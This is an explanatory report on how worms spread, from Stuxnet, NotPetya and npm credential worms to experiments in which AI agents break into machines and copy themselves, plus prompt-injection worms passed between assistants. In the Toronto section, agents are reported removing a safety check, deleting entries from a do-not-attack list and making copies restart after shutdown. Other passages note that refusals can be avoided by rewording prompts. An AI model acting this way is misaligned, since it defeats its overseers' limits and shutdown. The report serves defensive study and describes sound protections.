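The worm gained time before it was discovered. The earliest known sample of the version that spread widely dates from June 2009, and the Belarusian security company VirusBlokAda discovered the worm a year later, while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. An older version, which spread only through the project files, was in circulation by November 2007, but Symantec did not identify it until 2013.

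The comparison suggests that the extra ways of spreading made the later version easier to find. But it covers only two versions of one worm, and the computer restarts may have been bad luck for its authors. Slow worms that nobody has discovered are missing from the record, so the known cases probably understate how long such a worm can stay hidden.

### What catches slow intruders

Defences that don't depend on how fast a worm spreads either limit what an infected machine can reach or record actions that are suspicious even if they happen only once.

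Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only necessary connections between them. Weaver and colleagues describe a version in which each part, or cell, may be as small as one machine. A worm can spread freely inside a cell, but a device at the boundary detects scanning and blocks infected machines from contacting machines outside it. A worm that doesn't scan could pass the device. Fixed rules that forbid unnecessary connections apply to every worm, at any speed. Segmentation still has limits, since people carried Stuxnet into isolated networks on USB drives.

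Containment also has to cover the whole network, because a single uncovered machine could probe a block of 65,000 addresses in under two hours at 10 probes per second.

Login records can reveal intruders that connection counts miss. When an intruder uses a stolen password, the connection succeeds, so a test based on failed connections counts it as evidence that the activity is harmless. But the login record may show an accountant's account logging in to a factory controller for the first time, and one such login is enough reason to ask about it. Limiting each account to what its owner needs also reduces the number of machines an intruder can reach with a stolen password.

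Decoys are machines, accounts or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. They apply the principle of the network telescope inside an organisation, where an intruder who follows existing contacts may still come across them. If a share d of the targets an intruder might try are decoys, and the intruder can't tell them apart, the chance of trying n targets without touching one is

(1 − d)^n

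If one in twenty targets is a decoy, an intruder who tries 14 targets has about an even chance of touching a decoy, and one who tries 50 has about a 92 percent chance. An intruder can lower these odds by recognising decoys, but not by waiting longer between attempts. A reasoning agent might recognise decoys better than a scripted worm, which makes realistic decoys more important.

Records of outbound traffic help when malware reports to its operator or fetches something from outside. Stuxnet tried to contact two web domains, and Symantec counted infected machines by monitoring the traffic to them. That count, like those of Conficker, leaves out machines without an internet connection. An AI agent that calls a remote language model also has to send traffic out.

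All of these records have to go back far enough to cover the whole intrusion. Jung and colleagues describe an earlier system, SPICE, that collected suspicious packets for days or weeks and looked for connections between them, but needed much more computation than their own method. Even weeks of packets would cover only part of an intrusion as slow as Stuxnet's. An organisation that found Stuxnet in June 2010 would have needed login and traffic records going back a year to learn how it got in.

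## How can malware spread once every known hole is patched?

Malware can still spread by logging in with a valid password, because the machine treats it as a legitimate user. Conficker guessed weak passwords from a fixed list. Other malware steals working credentials from machines it has already infected. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a key file or an access token (a string of characters that lets a program act for a user). Using stolen credentials to move between machines inside a network is a common form of lateral movement.

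### A network of trust

Logins between machines can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from machine A to machine B if something on A would let malware log in to B and run a program there. That might be a saved key, or the session of an administrator who is logged in to A at that moment. Malware that starts on A can spread to any machine on a path of arrows leading from A. The pool N therefore depends on where the outbreak begins, whereas in the epidemic models it was the same for every starting point.

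Suppose a company has 1,000 office computers, all fully patched. The IT department set up 900 of them with the same administrator password. Malware that gets full control of one of the 900 and recovers the password can log in to the other 899.

The company then gives every computer its own password. Malware can no longer use one computer's password to get into another, unless somebody with wider access logs in to the infected computer. The support staff share an account that works on all 1,000 computers, and each working day they use it on 20 of them, picked at random. On average, it therefore takes 50 working days before they log in to a particular infected computer. Malware that stopped after an hour would almost certainly miss the account, while malware that stayed for three months would probably reach the whole company. If the staff had ten accounts, each valid on a separate group of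 100 computers, the malware could reach only 100.

For a larger network, let c be the average number of other machines that the credentials on one machine open. If those machines are a random selection, the share s of the network that a successful outbreak reaches satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−c s)

If the credentials on each machine open fewer than one other machine on average (c < 1), the outbreak stays small. At c = 2, it has an 80 percent chance of taking off, and if it does, it reaches about 80 percent of the network. Real credentials are not spread at random, so a network with a low average can still contain one account that opens every machine.

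### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack began on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and sent the malware to customers as an ordinary software update. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it had no working way to restore the files it encrypted.

NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also stole credentials and took over the accounts of anyone logged in to an infected machine. Microsoft (2017) found that it tried the exploit on a machine only if its other methods had failed. *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (Microsoft, 2018) reports that stolen identities accounted for most of the spread in the attacks Microsoft investigated. Microsoft thinks this is because WannaCry had prompted organisations to install the patch quickly. NotPetya still spread throughout one organisation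 that had patched 97 percent of its computers, where a worm that needed the flaw could have infected at most 3 percent.

The security company NCC Group saw the same pattern when it released a harmless replica of NotPetya on an isolated part of a client's network. The replica started on one machine with few access rights, then found and took control of three unpatched machines. Within ten minutes it had used stolen credentials to spread through the department's network, and it controlled all 107 machines when the client stopped the test after 45 minutes. If only those three machines were unpatched, this network was also 97 percent patched. The flaw probably still mattered, because control of the unpatched machines would have given the replica the rights to collect other people's credentials.

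The fastest reported spread inside a company was at the drug maker Merck. *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruling on whether insurers had to pay for the damage, reports about 10,000 infected machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. If the outbreak had grown from one machine by repeated doubling, it would have doubled every 7 seconds at first, about as fast as Slammer, and then only once in the next three and a half minutes. That would be an odd pattern for an epidemic. More likely, a few machines with powerful credentials each infected thousands of others directly, or the timing began after the outbreak did. The court had no reason to test the timing to settle the insurance dispute.

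Microsoft's *Overview of rapid cyberattacks* (2018) reports that these attacks took down most or all computer systems at the company's large customers in about an hour, leaving little time to respond. Several of those customers suffered $200 million to $300 million in damage.

WannaCry probed random internet addresses, but NCC Group saw NotPetya contact only machines on internal networks. NotPetya could also read lists of local addresses from the servers that assign them, so it wasted few attempts. Because it stayed on internal networks, it could not reach a company with no link to an infected network. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* describes a fixed period for spreading, 60 minutes by default, after which the infected machine restarted. NotPetya then made the machine unusable, much as Witty had done to its hosts.

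### How far recorded logins lead

Credentials are more useful to malware if it can also find the machines that accept them. Many administrators log in to other machines with SSH, a program for encrypted remote access. SSH keeps a list of the machines each user has connected to, so that it can recognise them next time. In 2004 a single attacker used such lists to get into universities, national laboratories and military sites.

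Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, collected these lists from 2,477 user accounts on 173 machines and found 12,035 different addresses. About 60 percent of the addresses were on networks close to the machine that stored them, and about 30 percent were far away. Among machines whose administrators submitted data for every user, half listed at least 14 distant addresses. The lists of the 5 percent of users with the most connections together covered more than 75 percent of the addresses.

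The researchers then followed the lists from machine to machine. From the median starting point, a worm could reach more than 100 machines in two steps and about 2,000 in three. These figures assume the worm can break into most SSH servers with an exploit, so they overstate how far it could spread with stolen credentials alone. But they also miss some of the spread, because only 173 machines had submitted their lists and every path ended when it reached a machine outside the study. The data are not enough to tell which error is larger.

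In the study, 276 of 447 key files (62 percent) had no password, so anyone who could read the file could use the key. Accounts with such a key listed 36 percent of the addresses. The share of addresses these keys could open was lower, because not every key would have worked at every address its account listed.

Guessing addresses would be far less efficient. Schechter and colleagues calculated that a thief whose stolen credentials worked on 1,000 distant accounts would need more than two million random probes, on average, to find the first. That many failed connections would set off the scan detectors that count them. The researchers recommended that detectors also check whether each SSH login succeeded, since a server can accept a connection and then reject the password. The developers of OpenSSH, the main free version of SSH, responded in 2005 by adding an option to store the addresses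 in scrambled form.

The researchers knew of no worm that spread through SSH without human involvement. Credential-stealing worms later spread widely through the software that developers share with one another.

### Worms in software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are pieces of ready-made code, from public registries such as npm, the largest for the JavaScript language. Installing a package can automatically run code on the programmer's computer. That computer often holds tokens for publishing packages, cloud services and GitHub, a site where developers store code in collections called repositories.

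A worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how it searched developers' infected computers for GitHub tokens and for keys to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The worm sent these credentials to the attackers and also posted them in a public repository. It then added its code to the other packages each developer could publish and used the developer's npm token to release them as new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could pass the worm on in the same way.

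According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the outbreak ended when the infected packages were taken down, and npm tightened its publishing rules, partly by requiring a second proof of identity from developers who publish from their own computers. But a larger wave followed on 21 to 23 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. This version deleted files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) links the timing to npm's plan to cancel an older type of token two weeks later.

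Several successors appeared in 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a February worm that could fall back on SSH if it failed to spread through npm and GitHub. It waited two to four days before spreading, so it was much slower than NotPetya.

The May outbreak began when attackers exploited a configuration mistake to run their code inside the automated release system of TanStack, a popular set of packages, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). They did not need a stolen password or token. The system could obtain npm publishing credentials whenever it made a release, so the infected versions came from the genuine source and passed a check of their origin. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. In a separate attack that month, one hijacked account published 639 infected versions in an hour,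 according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

ChainDrop, in August, also started in a release system, that of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives 444 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites another security company's count of more than 1,300. Another worm got into 42 GitHub repositories. Its npm packages were discovered in October, but it had been active since July, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026). Also in October, researchers spotted an infected version of a package from the software company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after its release, and it was soon removed, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

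| Outbreak | Malicious packages | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 500 | CISA |
| November 2025 | 796 | Datadog Security Labs |
| February 2026 | at least 19 | The Hacker News |
| May 2026 | 314 | IlSoftware.it |
| August 2026 | 444, or over 1,300 | *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*; TechRadar |
| October 2026, Tensorlake | 1 | Mishcon de Reya |

These are counts of packages, not computers. Download totals can't substitute for a count of computers, because they cover all versions of a package and include repeated installs by the same automated systems.

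Whether a package worm grows depends largely on how quickly somebody removes each infected version. Suppose people install a package d times an hour and the infected version stays up for T hours. If a share q of installations exposes a publishing token, and each token opens k more packages, then one infected package leads on average to

d T q k

others. The Tensorlake package had about 12,000 downloads a week, so 11 minutes would bring about 13 installations. With invented values of 1 percent for q and 5 for k, that makes 0.65 further packages, and the outbreak dies out. A package with a million downloads a week would infect about 55 others in the same 11 minutes. The real numbers would be lower, because many projects stay on a fixed older version, but for popular packages removal in minutes may still be too slow.

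Checking packages before anyone can install them avoids this race. In 2026, npm began holding each new version for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system scans it. But ITPro reports that in September four packages got through with a malicious file identical to one used in May, which security companies had known about for months.

### Taking credentials out of use

A software maker can't issue one patch that protects everybody from stolen passwords, because a password is supposed to work. Each owner has to find out which credentials the malware could have read and revoke (cancel) them. Cleaning the infected machine is not enough, because the attacker can use a copied password from anywhere. The malware can also steal more credentials the same day if an administrator logs in to another infected machine.

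Revoking a stolen token can also cause damage. The May version of the worm left a program running that checked whether a stolen token still worked and deleted the user's home folder if it didn't. Owners therefore have to disconnect an infected computer before they revoke its tokens, and the attacker can keep using the tokens elsewhere until they are revoked.

Tokens that expire automatically stop working even if nobody notices they were stolen. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is six months for a one-year token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes hinder slow intruders more than fast ones. An AI agent that took two days to get from one machine to the next could use a permanent key at any time, but most one-hour tokens would have expired. Expiry doesn't stop an intruder on a machine that can request new tokens, as in the May and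 August outbreaks. The remedy there is to restrict what code the machine may run and what its tokens may do.

Attackers can also use a short-lived token to create lasting access. iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) describes a November campaign that used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts. It was not a worm, but its malicious script could give the attackers new permanent keys to a victim's cloud services, and those keys could keep working after the owner revoked the original tokens. The security company Aikido found that accounts hit in a similar attack in October were about 1,000 times more likely than others to be hit again. Some owners may not have replaced their stolen credentials, although Aikido has not established that the same attacker was behind both campaigns.

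Inside a company, the most useful change is often to separate administrator accounts, so that the account for office computers does not work on servers and the most powerful accounts never log in to ordinary machines. This removes routes between machines even if nobody knows an intruder is there. Microsoft advises organisations to focus on stopping malware from gaining administrator privileges, rather than on blocking the tools it uses to run programs remotely. Administrators need at least one of those tools, and an intruder with valid credentials can use whichever one remains.

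After an attack by scripted malware, owners can more easily decide which credentials to revoke, because researchers can read the code and list the places it searched. ChainDrop, for example, looked in more than 140 file locations. A reasoning agent could also find a password in an old email or meeting notes, so owners would have to replace every credential it might have read. If the agent's copies share what they find, as the copies did in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, a password found by one copy could unlock a machine that only another copy can reach.

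## How fast and how far have AI agents spread in experiments?

To spread by itself, an AI agent has to get into another machine, copy itself there and start the copy. A complete copy includes the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the software that connects the model to its tools. The earliest experiments tested only the copying, on machines the agent already had permission to use.

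### Copying without breaking in

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University told agents to create a separate running copy of themselves on the same computer. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 9 of 10. In one failed attempt, the agent shut itself down by mistake.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the Fudan test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each agent had to copy itself to a second virtual machine. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two succeeded seven times, and a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on general tests tended to do better.

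The task in these tests was much easier than spreading like a worm, because the prompt told the agent where to request the second machine and which login to use, and the agent's own folder contained the scripts that start the model. The agent mostly had to copy files, install missing software and deal with errors. The researchers stopped small models after 40 minutes and large ones after two hours, so a successful copy took two hours at most.

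RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, scores agents separately on obtaining computing resources, getting model weights out of a system, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. An agent that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would meet that standard. The separate scores also don't show whether an agent could complete all the steps in sequence. If it had a 50 percent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about once in 16 attempts.

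AI agents' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues. The institute saw no agent try to replicate without a prompt.

### Breaking in as well

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI agents could both break into a system and copy themselves. In each run, the agent worked in one isolated environment, and a second contained a website with a single planted security flaw. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and prompted it to break in, find a login and set up a working copy of the model and its software. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

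| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
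| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' servers, so agents using them could not copy their own weights and copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results measure skill at the task, but only the Qwen models replicated themselves.

For most models, breaking in was easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 also got in every time it tried. The rise in the rate of working copies, from 6 percent for Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, therefore came from better success at moving the files and getting the copy to run.

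The rates in the last column leave out refusals. Counting refusals as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 15 percent. The rates without refusals are more relevant to an attacker, because refusals depended on the wording of the prompt, which an attacker can change. But refusals could interrupt a worm that is already spreading. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B had to attack the third target in a row, they refused in 327 of 421 runs, although they had the same weights as the model that started the chain.

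Copies that didn't refuse succeeded in 9 percent of runs against the second target and 6 percent against the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one launch in 900 would complete all three steps, but copies that could try again would get much further.

Air and colleagues also ran a complete chain on rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again until they stopped the experiment. The agent broke into each new machine through a different flaw, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. It made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of one every 54 minutes. A single chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

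If every copy kept attacking new machines at that pace, one attempt in three succeeded, and failures took as long as successes, the number of copies would double about every two hours and ten minutes, roughly five times more slowly than Code Red. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that suitable targets never run out. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences and a login stored where the flaw exposed it, which is rare on real websites. It also needed a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues expect that finding such machines would be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

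In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the test as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Experts also told Live Science that copying the largest model, which took up about 119 gigabytes, would look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in places that run AI models. Those places also have suitable GPUs, so file size may give less protection than the experts suggest. A worm would have less data to move if its copies did not each need their own model.

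### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that can spread to machines without a suitable GPU, including printers and cameras, because copies on those machines query a model running elsewhere. They tested it on a network of 33 virtual machines: 25 running Linux, four running Windows and four imitating devices such as a camera and a printer. Five of the Linux machines represented computers with GPUs.

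The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. They installed no antivirus or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other. They started one agent on an extra machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

The agent used one open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not retrain it, and Help Net Security notes that they withheld its name. They wrote software around it that keeps notes on each target, supplies guidance on known types of flaw and makes the agent abandon an approach that keeps failing. Guan and colleagues say this software made a fairly small model good enough.

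| Average per run | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Agent gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Agent started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 73.8 percent of the weaknesses identified (23.1 of 31.3), though Guan and colleagues describe this as 73.8 percent of the network. The counts are reliable because the researchers inspected the machines directly instead of trusting the worm's own records, since the agent could alter its code.

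The Toronto agent's longest line of copies had 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Each generation took about 33 hours, compared with less than an hour in Palisade's chain. Palisade's agent had one simple target at a time and knew its address, while the Toronto agent had to explore the network, choose a target and often try several times.

The results for individual machines add up to 996 attempts, of which 337, about one in three, gained administrator access. Guan and colleagues also give a success rate of 44 percent, which probably counts only the 82 percent of attempts in which the agent had identified the right weakness. That would make the overall rate 36 percent, close to one in three. In two-thirds of the failures that came after the agent identified the weakness, it had chosen a suitable attack but made mistakes in carrying it out, such as coding errors.

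Once the agent controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88 percent of the time. The Toronto researchers had given it prepared tools for this step, while Palisade's agents had to work out the installation themselves. That difference probably explains much of why copying was easier than taking control in Toronto but harder for most models at Palisade.

On the three machines whose flaws were newer than the model's training, the agent gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of these flaws, it could read published instructions for exploiting them, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This shows that the agent could apply new instructions to a real machine, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could work out an attack from a notice that only describes the flaw.

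### Why the worm grew in a straight line

The agent spread from one machine to 20.4 in a week, which means it doubled every 39 hours on average. That doubling time is about 16,000 times Slammer's published 8.5 seconds and 90 times Code Red's. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of queries the agent sends its model about each target.

The average doubling time is misleading because the worm did not grow by doubling. Guan and colleagues describe its growth as linear at first and slower later, and it took about five days to reach half the network. The table compares this with two simple models that also reach half the network on day five. One is a logistic curve with an early doubling time of one day, and the other adds 3.1 infected machines a day.

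| Infected machines after | 1 day | 2.5 days | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2 | 5 | 16.5 | 26 |
| 3.1 new machines a day | 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 23 |
| Toronto worm | | | about 16.5 | 20.4 |

At a steady 3.1 machines a day, the worm takes eight hours to go from one machine to two, but two and a half days to go from eight to 16.

The network's small size partly explains this. Going from one machine to 33 takes only about five doublings, while Code Red went through more than 18. Even the logistic curve is nearly straight while the infected share rises from a quarter to three-quarters, here from eight machines to 25. So only the first two or three days can distinguish the two models. Averaging 15 runs also straightens the curve if some runs start quickly and others slowly.

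But the copies also became less productive. The worm made about 66 attempts per run, or one every two and a half hours. With 11 or 12 copies running on average, each copy started an attempt about once a day. The first agent must have been faster, because linear growth implies that it captured its first machine within about eight hours.

One reason is that some machines were much harder than others. On the easiest, all 15 attempts succeeded. The six hardest accounted for 310 of the 996 attempts but only 19 captures across all 15 runs. The agents took most of the easy machines early, and later copies kept failing on the hard ones. The worm also could not get into several machines until it had found a password stored on another machine.

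The copies also ran short of targets. An average run ended with about 20 copies and 13 machines without a copy. The worm prevents two copies from attacking the same machine at once, so at least seven copies had no machine to attack.

The way the researchers supplied the model may have mattered too. They ran all 15 experiments at the same time and served them from a shared pool of 30 GPUs, so each run could have about ten requests in progress at once. If the copies together can ask the model R questions per hour, and capturing a machine takes q questions on average, then

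dI/dt = R/q

In this experiment, R did not grow when the worm captured a machine marked as having a GPU. A worm limited by a fixed R adds machines at a constant rate, however many copies it has. If each copy sent one request at a time, the limit would have started to matter at about ten copies. The limit would then explain the slowdown in the second half of the week better than the straight-line growth at the start.

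Outside this experiment, a worm could increase R by capturing machines with GPUs, and its growth could become exponential again, but it would start with less computing power. Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker who begins with a single suitable machine may be slower than their times suggest, because one GPU in their pool could handle only three to six requests at once.

The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up the model on captured machines by giving the agent administrator access to the five GPU machines. It started a copy with its own running model in 22 of 32 attempts. The main experiment never combined this step with breaking in. In that experiment, requests from every copy passed back through its parent copies to the first machine, so it did not test the researchers' claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

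The worm's growth in a larger network is hard to predict from this. It might grow faster than the straight-line trend, because copies would not run out of targets, especially easy ones, so soon. But a larger network would probably also contain many machines the agent could not exploit.

### Repairs and one missed copy

Unlike a scripted worm, the Toronto agent sometimes fixed mistakes in its own code. On some types of machine, new copies stopped as soon as they started, because a safety check meant to confirm that the worm was inside the test network did not recognise the system. Several times, the parent agent read the error message, found the check, removed it without being instructed to, and started the copy successfully. In another case, an agent could not install the software it needed on a new machine, worked out why and found another way.

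The agents also got around deliberate limits. The researchers had included a list of machines that the worm must not attack, and agents sometimes removed a machine they had chosen as a target. In two runs, an agent arranged for its copy to restart automatically if somebody shut it down. The real containment was outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not change it, and it held throughout.

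In one run the researchers accidentally included a file of the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found and shared the passwords, and the worm spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network. They left this run out of the main results, but it supports the idea that the worm's speed in the other runs was limited by finding a way into each machine rather than by copying itself.

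### What the test network left out

Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable. On the internet in 2001, only about one in 12,000 random probes found a machine vulnerable to Code Red. Code Red could still spread because a failed probe took seconds at most, whereas a reasoning agent can spend hours on a machine before giving up.

If each copy makes one attempt a day and one in three succeeds, as in the Toronto experiment on average, each copy captures a machine every three days. If only one machine in ten had a weakness, and the agent spent as long on the others, each copy would need a month to capture one. A capable agent might give up sooner on machines without a weakness, but the experiment didn't measure how much sooner, because every target had one.

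The experiment also can't show how long the worm would survive on a defended network, because nobody tried to detect or remove it during the main runs and the removal rate was therefore zero. The worm did not hide, and Guan and colleagues found that it left consistent traces that monitoring tools could look for. An attacker might build a stealthier version, but network segmentation would limit its spread.

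Suitable GPUs were also unusually common in the experiment. Five of the 33 machines represented computers that had one, while Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet do.

### Worms made of text

Some worms are pieces of text that get an AI assistant to pass them on to other assistants. They spread without breaking into a machine or copying a model. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 example that spread between applications built on language models. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied a newer kind of target, assistants that run continuously, keep notes in files and post messages in shared channels.

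An attacker posts a message in a channel that an AI assistant reads. The assistant treats the message as an instruction and saves it, or a summary of it, in its notes. Many assistants wake at regular intervals to check their notes for unfinished tasks. At the next check, the assistant reads the saved text and posts it where other assistants will see it, and they do the same. Zha and Wang tested this on three open-source systems, using only their own accounts. In each system, the text passed along a chain of three assistants without human help after the first message. It also passed between assistants on different systems.

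The worm's speed depends mainly on how often the assistants check their notes. If they all check every 30 minutes and messages arrive at random times, the worm's text waits 15 minutes on average before an assistant passes it on. A chain of three then takes about 45 minutes, or a day and a half if they check once a day. Zha and Wang write that such a worm could reach every connected assistant within minutes if checks are frequent. They give no measured times, so this is an inference from the intervals.

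How many assistants the worm reaches at each step depends on which ones share a channel. One post in a channel with 50 vulnerable assistants could reach all of them in a single round, without repeated doubling. The worm would then stop unless some of them also posted elsewhere. Like the contagion worms that Staniford and colleagues described in 2002, it follows existing connections. The victims' owners pay for all the computing, because each assistant uses its own model.

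It is unclear how many assistants would obey. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time in the tests, but Zha and Wang did not say how many attempts they made. Both are small models from before 2026, and more capable models may be better at recognising such messages.

Zha and Wang also tried removing permissions in one of the systems. An assistant that could not post messages kept the text in its notes but did not spread it, while one that could not write files passed the text on but did not store it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but made the assistant much less useful.

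They therefore propose a defense that tracks where text came from. It would refuse to reload notes that contain untrusted text while the assistant can still take risky actions. After the assistant reads an outside message, the defense would also stop it from posting messages or changing its lasting notes. This blocked every attack they tried on one system without disrupting its normal work. Their proof that the defense stops such worms in general assumes that it catches every risky file read and labels everything the assistant writes afterwards as untrusted. A single unmonitored route into the assistant's notes would break that assumption.

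## What does it cost an AI agent to carry its model or to call one remotely?

The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte packet. A reasoning agent also needs a language model, which is millions of times larger. Each copy of the agent can carry the model's weights, a few powerful machines can run the model and answer requests from the other copies, or the copies can send their requests to a commercial AI service. The table compares these options for a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

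| | Every copy holds the weights | A few strong machines serve the rest | Copies call a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to each new machine | about 13 GB | a small program | a small program |
| Hardware needed | enough memory for the whole model, on one machine or several | a few machines with GPUs | any networked device |
| What defenders can see | a very large download, then days of heavy processor use | many machines sending requests to one | requests to an AI company, and charges on somebody's account |
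| Where to cut it off | at each copy separately | at the strong machines | at the AI company |

### Moving the weights

A model file's approximate size is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter. Cutting that to 4 bits makes the file four times smaller but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB, or 32 million times as much as Slammer. Real files can be larger than this estimate. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) installed a model with one billion parameters at 4 bits, and the file was 768 MB instead of 500 MB.

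| | Size | Time to transfer at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.0002 seconds |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 768 MB | 5 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits | about 4.5 GB | 30 minutes |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B at 4 bits | about 13 GB | 87 minutes |
| Largest model in Palisade's test | 119 GB | 13 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | over 1 TB | more than 4.5 days |

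*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) points out that new copies could download the weights from a public hub, a website that stores open-weight models, instead of from an infected machine. That would often be faster, because most home connections upload more slowly than they download. But the hub's operator could see which addresses requested the file and refuse those requests.

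### Fifteen television boxes

In a study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, its researchers Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm could run its own model on cheap household devices. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them. They chose Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which is fast for its size because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. All 26 billion must be in memory, however, and no box had more than 4 GB, so the researchers split the model across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about one every two and a half seconds.

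Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that, at such speeds, Qwen3.5-9B would need an estimated 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours. The researchers calculated these times from the speed of the boxes and the number of tokens models had needed in setup experiments.

Let B be the size of the model in bits, W the speed of the connection, n the number of tokens that setup takes, and v the number of tokens the hardware produces per second. The time for one new copy is then roughly

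T = B/W + n/v

If the estimate for Gemma uses the measured 0.39 tokens per second, n is between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens. Copying the model takes about an hour and a half at 20 megabits per second. Generating the tokens takes 50 to 100 times as long, so an infinitely fast connection would shorten the total time by at most 2 percent.

Copying and generating tokens would take equally long only if the model produced about 19 to 40 tokens per second, which a data-centre GPU can do. Splitting a model across machines is not the main reason the boxes are slow. BigScience's *Petals*, a network of volunteers who each run part of a model on their own GPU, reports up to 6 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters. At that speed, Gemma's setup would take 5 to 10 hours.

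### What the replication test left out

In a separate test, the researchers tried the whole sequence on eight emulated Android devices, which were programs imitating devices on Google's cloud computers. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had simplified several parts of the task:

- Each device had an open debugging port that asked for no password, so the agent did not have to break in.
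- GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because the emulated devices could not hold it.
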